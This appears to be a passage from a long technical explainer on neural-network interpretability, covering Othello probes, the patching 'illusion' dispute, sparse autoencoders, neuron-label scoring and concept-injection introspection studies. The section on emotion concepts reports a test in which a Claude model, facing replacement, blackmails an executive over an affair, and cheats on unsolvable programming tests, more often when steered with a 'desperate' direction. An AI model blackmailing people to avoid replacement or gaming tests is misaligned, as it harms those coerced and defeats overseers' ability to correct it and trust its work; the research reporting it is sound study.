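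In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found this simpler code and tested it by steering. They added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square at each layer, instead of adjusting activations step by step. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

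Both teams' interventions worked, so their success did not show which code was simpler. At any single move, changing a disc from black to white is the same edit as changing its owner. The two codes differ over successive moves, because adding a fixed "mine" direction should make a disc black on black's turn and white on white's. Nanda and colleagues also found that some of the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens, drew only on moves by the player about to move, or only on moves by the opponent. This is evidence for the "mine" and "yours" code that does not come from a probe.

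A probe can sort activations only into the categories its trainer chose. The nonlinear probe classified black and white with over 98% accuracy, but its answers gave no sign of a simpler code. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model and add that what counts as simple depends on the chosen quantity. For example, if a network that computes gravity stored the square of a distance, a linear probe could read the squared distance but not the distance.

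Later studies found similar representations in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language models trained on Othello, with up to 99% accuracy.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the model first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. This does not fully fit the second half of the game, where Nanda and colleagues found that the model often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board representation still changed late-game predictions as expected, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The representation therefore influences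 those predictions, but the model may also have a shortcut, perhaps because most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves.

### The dispute over patching

Patching along a direction can produce exactly the predicted output even if the network does not normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that takes in a number *x*, computes the activation (*x*, 0, *x*), then multiplies the entries by 0, 2 and 1 and adds them up. The output is *x*, and it comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were not always 0.

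Suppose we now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along a direction that weights the first two entries equally and leaves out the third. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is (2 × 2) + 1 = 5. The network seems to store its number along this direction, although the patch never changed the third entry. The two inputs differed in the disconnected first entry, and the patch moved part of that difference into the dormant second entry.

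Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to somebody, the model fills in "Mary". To do this, it keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers searched by computer for a direction that would make the model answer as if the names were in the other order, both in the 3,072 numbers inside one layer and in that layer's output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

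| What the researchers patched | Inside the layer | In the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that could not influence the output by itself. Patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of that part of the layer with random numbers, which cannot contain a learned concept, and found a more effective direction there. The direction in the layer's output, however, passed the same tests.

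Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test would reject even the correct direction in the small network. They split the third entry's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and the remainder is shorter. Once rescaled, it gives 5, and the correct direction passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves that one. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works.

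Wu and colleagues also note that patching inside the layer changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as finding nothing. They add that a percentage reduction can mislead, since a fall in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the preference without changing the answer. In this case the initial preference was much stronger, about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction (on the logarithmic scale the researchers used) leaves it at about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change for one part of one layer.

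Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual knowledge, is stronger. The search in that experiment used only one pair of facts, so it could find a direction that produced the desired answer without representing anything general. The experiment with names avoided this problem by testing on new names and sentences.

Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", saying these results reflect how networks distribute information over many numbers. Makelov and colleagues accept that in the small network the distinction between directions depends on the choice of axes. For identifying a concept, it matters most that a patch may work through a combination of values that ordinary inputs never produce. Researchers can check for this by removing the disconnected part and by patching the whole activation. The two teams agree on the direction in the layer's output, where patching switched the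 answer in 70–75% of cases.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used steering on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. To reduce unrelated influences, they also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. In one check, they changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol. The reading for "terrified" in late layers was higher at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg.

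The team then steered an early version of the model in a blackmail test. (The final version recognized the scenario as a test too often to be useful.) The model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be replaced, and it learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. These are the rates of blackmail when the researchers added or subtracted a direction at 5% of an activation's typical length:

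| Direction | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| "Calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |

The "desperate" direction also affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers subtracted the direction at 10% strength and in about 70% when they added it. In one such run, the model's text showed no sign of desperation.

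Testing several strengths revealed side effects that would have been missed by measuring the blackmail rate at only one. Adding "angry" raised the blackmail rate at first, but at higher strengths the rate fell because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate, so the effect of "desperate" isn't simply due to adding a negative emotion, or any emotion direction.

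These experiments show that the "desperate" direction can change the model's behavior, but they don't show that desperation is the best description of the direction. The direction also raises the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", and characters in stories about desperation are often short of time and options. Urgency alone might produce the same behavior. To test this, researchers could build one direction from stories about people who are rushed but hopeful and another from stories about people in slow, hopeless trouble, then compare their effects. Sofroniew and colleagues say that other representations are certainly involved in blackmail and cheating.

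It is unclear how far the results extend to other models. Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the study on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The replication met 9 of 11 criteria, but steering had notably different effects on behavior.

### The insult filter

The owner of the invented website can now test whether the filter uses the signal for belittling that the probe detected. The owner takes 40 comments of each kind and writes down two predictions. If the filter relies on belittling, removing the belittling direction should reduce the flags on insults. If it relies on swearing, removing a swearing direction should reduce the flags on comments with swear words, friendly or not. All the numbers below are invented.

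| Flags out of 40 | No edit | Belittling removed | Swearing removed | Belittling added | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults with swear words | 40 | 40 | 9 | 40 | 40 |
| Polite insults | 8 | 7 | 8 | 33 | 9 |
| Friendly swearing | 36 | 36 | 3 | 38 | 35 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 1 |

Removing the belittling direction changes one verdict out of 160, while removing the swearing direction changes 64. Before concluding that the filter barely uses belittling, the owner should train a new probe on the edited activations, in case the information remains along another direction. If the new probe does no better than chance, the most likely explanation for the missed polite insults is that the filter detects the belittling but hardly uses it when deciding what to flag.

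Adding the direction still has a large effect, so the later layers can respond to it, but this doesn't show that they respond to belittling in particular. To check, the owner asks the model whether the writer of each comment is complaining. The model answers yes for 9 of the 40 polite insults and 2 of the 40 comments in the "neither" group. With the belittling direction added, it answers yes for 27 of the "neither" comments. If the direction stood only for belittling, that count should have been closer to the 9 for real polite insults. "Hostility" may be a better description, and the owner can test it on angry complaints that belittle nobody.

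## Finding features without naming them first and labeling them from examples

The owner of the comment filter could test for belittling and swearing because somebody had thought of both. "Hostility" came up only after an edited model gave an unexpected answer. To find concepts that nobody has proposed, researchers can first collect units inside the network, then look at what each one responds to and label it. The units may be the network's own neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

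### How a sparse autoencoder works

From an activation *h*, the SAE computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ a constant, and any negative result becomes zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adding up the results:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize the average, over a great many activations, of

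‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on the total strength, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. No one specifies the concepts in advance. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text.

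The first section's three directions, set 120 degrees apart, show what the penalty does. Suppose an activation is twice the first direction. The strengths (2, 0, 0) rebuild it exactly, but so do (3, 1, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. The strengths total 2 and 5, so the penalty is smaller for the first solution. With λ = 0.2, lowering the first strength to 1.9 reduces the sum of error and penalty, since it adds 0.01 to the error and takes 0.02 off the penalty. SAEs of this kind therefore understate how strongly features are present. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation.

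An SAE's features and labels don't cover the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct, and that part can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time made the model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that such conversions into computing power are hard to make accurately. The estimate is also two years old, but the problem applies to any SAE whose reconstruction is imperfect.

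### From passages to a label

The usual labeling procedure is the same for neurons and SAE features:

1. Run a large body of text through the network and record the feature's strength at every token.
2. Collect the passages with the highest values and mark the tokens on which the feature was strong.
3. Give these passages to a language model, the labeler, and ask what the marked tokens have in common.
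4. Give the label to a scorer, usually another language model, and test whether the label helps it predict the feature's behavior on other passages.

The label can depend on which passages are chosen in step 2. If the twenty strongest passages for a feature are all insults that contain swear words, "insult" and "swearing" fit them equally well, and the labeler has no way to choose between them. Using a different body of text may also produce a different label for the same neuron. Feldhus and Kopf add that labelers tend to write summaries that are too broad.

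### Four kinds of score

In **simulation**, the scorer reads the label and a passage and guesses the feature's strength on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. Suppose a feature has the values 0, 0, 0, 8, 2 on the words "You are a bloody fool". A scorer given the label "swearing" might guess 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, for a correlation of 0.97. A scorer given "insult" might guess 0, 0, 0, 4, 10, for a correlation of 0.40. A low score may be due to a poor guess by the scorer rather than a poor label, because the scorer has to turn a few words into numbers.

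In **detection**, the scorer reads the label and a passage and gives a yes-or-no judgment on whether anything in the passage fits the label. Usually, the feature fires (has a strength above zero, or above some threshold) on half the passages and not on the other half.

**Fuzzing** is detection with some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. If "bloody" is marked in "That was bloody brilliant", a scorer given the label "insult" should judge that it doesn't fit. If the feature fires on "bloody" in that sentence, this judgment counts against the label.

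**Output-based scoring** tests how a feature affects the text the model writes. The researcher steers with the feature while the model writes, and a judge tries to match the resulting text to the right label. This can reveal a role that the other scores miss. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect on the output is easy to describe, but its inputs seem to mix hacking with scripture, and an automatic label written from the passages that activate it doesn't mention "John".

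### The first large catalog

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied the procedure to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4 both to label the neurons and to score the labels. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 neurons had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

Even these low scores may overstate the labels' accuracy. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 of these neurons, for which GPT-4's guesses had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real values. For each neuron, the published files list five passages on which it was most active, then others chosen at random. A rule that used only this order, without any label, scored 0.227. Chen found the rule after looking at the data, so its margin over GPT-4 is probably somewhat exaggerated.

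Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined the same catalog in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They first tested whether each neuron fires on all inputs that mention the concept in its label, and only on those. They then edited the neuron to see whether the model's handling of the concept changed, the same standard of use that the previous section applied to probes. Even the labels with the best scores had high error rates, and the edits had little or no effect.

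### A good detection score for a bad label

A label can do well in detection and badly under the "all and only" standard. In an invented example, a feature from the insult filter fires on 200 of 10,000 passages, and the labeler writes "insult". A careful reader finds that 500 passages contain an insult, including 150 of the 200 on which the feature fires.

The label covers 150 of the 200 firings, a recall of 75%. But the feature fires on only 150 of the 500 passages that fit the label, a precision of 30%. F1 combines the two figures and is low if either one is:

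F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.30 × 0.75 / 1.05 ≈ 0.43

Suppose a scorer who recognizes insults perfectly takes a detection test with 100 passages on which the feature fires and 100 on which it doesn't. The scorer correctly predicts that the feature fires on about 75 of the first group. The second group is drawn from 9,800 passages, of which 350 contain insults, so only three or four of its passages should contain one. The scorer gets about 96% of that group right, which brings the average for the two groups to about 86%. The test hides the label's main fault because it includes so few of the insults on which the feature doesn't fire.

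The table compares "insult" with a better label, "swearing", and with two deliberately damaged versions of "insult".

| Label | Passages it fits | Also fire the feature | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Insult" | 500 | 150 | 75% | 30% | 0.43 | 86% |
| "Swearing" | 220 | 190 | 95% | 86% | 0.90 | 97% |
| "Insult" plus 500 random passages | 1,000 | 153 | 76% | 15% | 0.25 | 84% |
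| A random half of the insults | 250 | 75 | 38% | 30% | 0.33 | 68% |

The damaged versions follow two sanity checks from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). One check adds random examples to those that a label fits, and the other removes some at random. Any usable score should fall in both cases, yet many common scores barely changed. In the invented example, recall fails the first check and precision fails the second. F1 falls in both, but balanced detection loses only two points when adding passages unrelated to insults doubles the number the label covers.

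A researcher who can't check 10,000 passages can make the detection test harder by taking many of the non-activating passages from rude comments, where the labels "insult" and "swearing" are more likely to lead to different predictions.

### Several labels per feature, and labelers that experiment

A single label will fit poorly if a feature responds to several unrelated things. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, therefore sampled 1,000 passages from the top 1% of each feature's activation range and sorted them by topic into five clusters. A language model wrote a label for each cluster. To score a label, another model wrote ten texts on the label's topic, and the researchers compared the feature's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The table gives the results as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

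| Units | Earlier method, one label | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The improvement for neurons appears only when each neuron is scored by the best of its five labels. Some of that improvement is luck, because each label is tested on only ten texts. Labels unrelated to a neuron would score around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five would average about 0.61. The scores of 0.85 and 0.71 are well above this, which suggests that at least one of the five labels often describes something real.

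PRISM shows no improvement for SAE features, although the paper's text reports that it scores best across all models. The low scores may be partly due to the scoring formula, which counts a tie as a failure. Ties are likely because an SAE feature is exactly zero on most texts.

PRISM's labeler still works from a fixed set of passages. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several labels for a feature, writes passages that fit some of the labels but not others, measures the feature's response and revises the labels. For the invented feature, such an agent could test "How brave of you to publish this" and "That was bloody brilliant", and reject the label "insult" after those two measurements.

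### Scores that don't depend on the label or the network

A high score can come from an uninteresting feature. Chen cites two studies, by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs scored close to normal ones even though the transformer's weights or the SAE's directions were random. A random network still computes different activations for different words, so one of its features may fire reliably on "bloody", and the label "the word *bloody*" would then be accurate. The score measures how easily people can describe the feature. To claim that the network learned the concept in training, a researcher has to show that the trained network does better than a random one, as the Othello researchers did when they compared their probes with probes on an untrained network.

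Chen's own study examines how software builds the test passages. Neuronpedia, a public website with catalogs of features, stores past fuzzing tests and each scorer's answers. In a passage where the feature fires, the software marks the tokens on which its strength is at least 30% of its maximum in that passage. In a passage where the feature is silent, the software marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number on which the feature was active in the firing passages, rounded up. That average includes tokens below the 30% threshold, so silent passages get more marks. For 500 features of GPT-2 Small, firing passages had 1.9 marks on average and silent passages had 3.6.

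A rule that counts the marks can therefore do well without the label or the text. When Chen supplied the number of marks that the silent passages had, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for language models given the labels. A second rule inferred this number from the marks in each test. On 500 further features, it reached 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for the language models. In a smaller set of tests on the model Gemma-2-2B, the result for the second rule was inconclusive.

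These figures don't show that the language models used the shortcut. Chen checked two of them and found that neither followed the number of marks, and equalizing the marks left the accuracy of one unchanged. A scorer trained on such data is more likely to learn the shortcut. Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of those where the feature fires, it fires most strongly in the middle. A small model trained without labels to predict how strongly features fire on these passages scored 83% as high as the same model trained with labels.

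Chen also cut passages from ordinary text at random positions. On these, one scorer's guesses correlated with the real values at 0.331 on average when it was given the right label and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label. The labels therefore carried information, but less than a score of 0.8 or 0.9 on a standard test suggests. Rankings of features seem more trustworthy than the scores, since features that scored well on the stored passages tended to score well on ordinary text too (a rank correlation of 0.73). Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get without the label, and checking that a shuffled label does no better than that rule.

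### Splitting, absorption and different training runs

An accurate label for an SAE feature may describe an artifact of the SAE rather than a unit of the network. One reason is **splitting**, in which a single feature in a small SAE often becomes several narrower features in a larger one. *Towards Monosemanticity* found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a small SAE and three in a larger one. A small SAE might also have one feature for swearing where a larger one has a separate feature for each swear word. Both could reconstruct the same activations well, so counting features doesn't establish how many concepts the network has.

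**Absorption** is more troublesome, because it leaves holes in a feature that seems to have a simple label. It follows from the penalty on strength. Suppose that the network represents swearing along a direction *u* and the particular word "bloody" along a perpendicular direction *v*, both of length 1. The activation for "bloody" is then *u* + *v*. The SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- with a "swearing" feature and a "bloody" feature, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ;
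- with one feature along (*u* + *v*)/√2 at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

Both solutions are exact, but the second needs only one active feature for "bloody" instead of two, so training favors it. The "swearing" feature then fires on other swear words but not on "bloody". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) reported the same pattern in a feature for words that begin with S, which could fail to fire on "short" because another feature had taken over that word. An SAE that keeps only a fixed number of features has a similar incentive, because the second solution leaves room for another feature. Anyone using the "swearing" feature to find swearing would miss every "bloody", and the twenty passages where the feature fires most strongly would not show this.

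The dictionary also depends on the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs of the same design on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only these starting numbers, and found that two dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features. A single dictionary therefore can't serve as an inventory of the network's concepts, though a feature found in one run may still be useful, and different dictionaries may be partial samples of a larger set. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* criticizes the safety strategy of listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe, which would need such an inventory. It argues that weak versions of the idea behind this strategy are probably true but that the strong versions probably aren't.

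### Are the neurons readable after all?

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any idea of what it did. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project on GPT-2 XL and now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. According to Cammarata, most neurons in current models have one main job, so researchers can study the network without first training an SAE.

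InceptionV1, an early image classifier, supplied the best-known examples of superposition. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were interpretable, but Cammarata puts the share at 99–100% after later improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would predict.

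Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B in which the positive and negative sides of each neuron are counted as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix topics developed through what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

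The share of neurons with a single meaning depends on how one treats weak activations and closely related meanings, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The history of the "iy" neuron makes its responses understandable, but only after somebody has seen them. A person who knew that it responded to "iy" and "diy" is unlikely to have predicted "do it yourself". To identify a concept, a label has to let people predict such responses, and the share of "clean" neurons doesn't measure whether it does.

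A companion study does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many small networks, the "experts", on each token. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, which a judge model then used in three tests:

- The judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text.
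- It guessed the neuron's strength token by token in passages where the neuron was very active. Putting these guesses in place of a removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the weakest of these results, for the same reason that "insult" scored 86%. If a neuron fires in only 2% of passages, most of the passages such a judge picks out would be false alarms. The second result is much better evidence because the guesses had to be accurate enough for the rest of the network to use. But it covers only strong firings, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

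To defend the focus on strong firings, they also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts for each token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied by measuring how many neurons each of 23 models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, needs to stay within the same 2.9%. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest model in that family has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's experiment didn't switch off any neurons in one expert that runs on every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

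These numbers are compatible with the claim that a typical neuron has one job, but they make it less useful, since nobody can follow a computation by reading 286,000 labels for every token. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center made a related criticism, estimating that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still know very little about how neurons work together. Cammarata says it is an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

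Other respondents dispute how much is new. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda objected that the essay uses "readable" too loosely. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Both comments came before the companion study, which partly addresses Potts's criticism. inneratom-ai plans a labeling study to test the 90% figure.

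Neurons and SAEs may also suit different parts of a model. The neurons in this dispute are inside the small network that each layer applies to each token. Their output goes into the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs more compression, but not in the neurons, because overlapping features everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, a researcher could read the neurons directly but would still need an SAE or a probe for the residual stream, whose individual entries have no particular meaning.

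Shone and Dunlap's results are consistent with this. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so its effect on the output varies less with context than the inputs that activate it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that changing the model's answer to a factual question usually required editing many neurons, most of which had some connection with the fact. Searching for a single neuron that holds a fact, or the concept of an insult, may therefore fail even if every neuron has a good label.

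Neurons have one clear advantage over SAE features because they belong to the network and don't change when somebody trains another dictionary. But they aren't the best detectors of a concept that somebody can already name. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally found harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Similarly, Feldhus and Kopf cite work from 2025 in which SAE features did worse than linear probes. The owner of the filter, who can already name belittling and swearing, should keep the probes for those concepts and use a catalog of labeled units to look for distinctions that nobody has thought to test.

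## Asking the model what is active inside it

In the invented example, the comment filter missed most polite insults even though a probe could detect belittling in its activations. The site's owner might ask the model whether it detected any belittling in "How brave of you to publish this before learning the subject". If it says yes, it may only have reread the comment, which is still in the conversation, and any capable model could have given the same answer. Unlike a definition, the answer is useful only if it depends on the network's internal state at that moment.

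A model's report can sound convincing even if it is wrong, because models learn from human writing how people describe their thoughts. To check a report, researchers need a case where they already know something about what the activations contain.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that first appeared in 2025, created such cases by steering. The method, called concept injection, works as follows:

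1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the activation just before its answer begins. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The result is a direction for "bread".
2. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on half the trials.
3. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. On injection trials, add the direction at one layer while the model processes the question and writes its answer. On control trials, add nothing.
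4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and claims the detection before mentioning the concept.

The order in step 4 matters because a model steered towards bread will soon write about bread, and could then infer from its own words that something is wrong. In one trial with a late layer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of the denial, and then changed its answer.

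Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never claimed a detection in 100 control trials, which rules out a false-alarm rate above about 3%, by the calculation in the section on choosing cases. At low strengths it usually reported nothing. At high strengths the concept dominated its answer. With "dust", for example, the model described a speck of dust as though it were seeing one.

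To test whether injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Random directions had to be injected much more strongly to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

The results depend heavily on the explanation in step 2. When the question was only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers seemed to reflect the injected concept. Someone who relies on a model to report injected concepts without that explanation will therefore miss nearly all of them.

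Another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether a model consults its earlier state without being explicitly asked to. The experimenter forced the model to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called the word an accident. If the experimenter had also injected the "bread" direction before the forced word, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the direction after the forced word did not have a similar effect, so the claim of intention depended on the earlier activations.

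### Noticing a change and naming it

To succeed in Lindsey's test, the model must both detect a disturbance and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) scored these two abilities separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open models.

| Model | Detection, best layer | Correct naming, best layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
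| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These rates leave out incoherent answers, which were common at some layers and strengths. There were also just 30 control trials, and finding no false alarms in them rules out only rates above about 10%.

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's commonest wrong answer, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever the injected concept was. Three further experiments suggest that the two abilities have different sources:

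- The researchers put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, where it would normally have said "Ok". At the layer with the largest gain, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection never rose by more than 11.4 points at any layer.
- They stopped steering before the answer began. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at later layers the injected word appeared much less often.
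- They measured how soon Qwen named a concept. Wrong names came about 12 words into the answer, and right ones between 15 and 43 words in, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. A model can still name the concept correctly because steering it with a "bread" direction makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any text. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people confabulate the causes of their own behavior.

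There is good evidence that naming a concept and detecting it have separate sources, but calling detection "content-agnostic" goes a little too far if it suggests that the concept makes no difference. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. A detector can respond to some concepts more than others and still supply only a yes or no to the part of the network that writes the answer.

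Some experiments supply the "yes" for the model and test only whether it can name the injected word. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), the experimenters began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought about a certain word, and left the model to fill in the word. The injected word was the most likely next word in 49 of 101 cases for one model and 93 of 99 for another. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't show that either model would have detected the injection unprompted.

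Checking for a bias towards "yes" also requires more than one control. Lederman and Mahowald asked the steered Qwen model whether it felt as though it had hands, and at one promising setting it said yes 29% of the time. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting it claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it said yes to either control question, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect. But at many other layers, the model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so detection rates at those layers are not evidence of introspection.

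In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed a model ten labeled words, injected a concept at one of them, and asked for the label of the altered word, or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on text it had already written, and no other model had to judge the result. Three models averaged 44%, 54% and 66% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. A general push towards "yes" can't explain this, because the question was not yes-or-no. Injecting random directions of the same size left accuracy below chance.

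The figures apply to the 300 concepts on which each model did best in earlier trials, so they overstate performance on concepts in general. False alarms were also much more common than in Lindsey's test. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 63% of trials without an injection, and in 13% when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

### How an injection changes the answer

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection, using features from a second network that imitates the small network in each layer. They found features, which they call gates, that push the answer towards "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Many features in earlier layers become more active as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates, so an injection leads to "yes" mainly by turning off a default "no".

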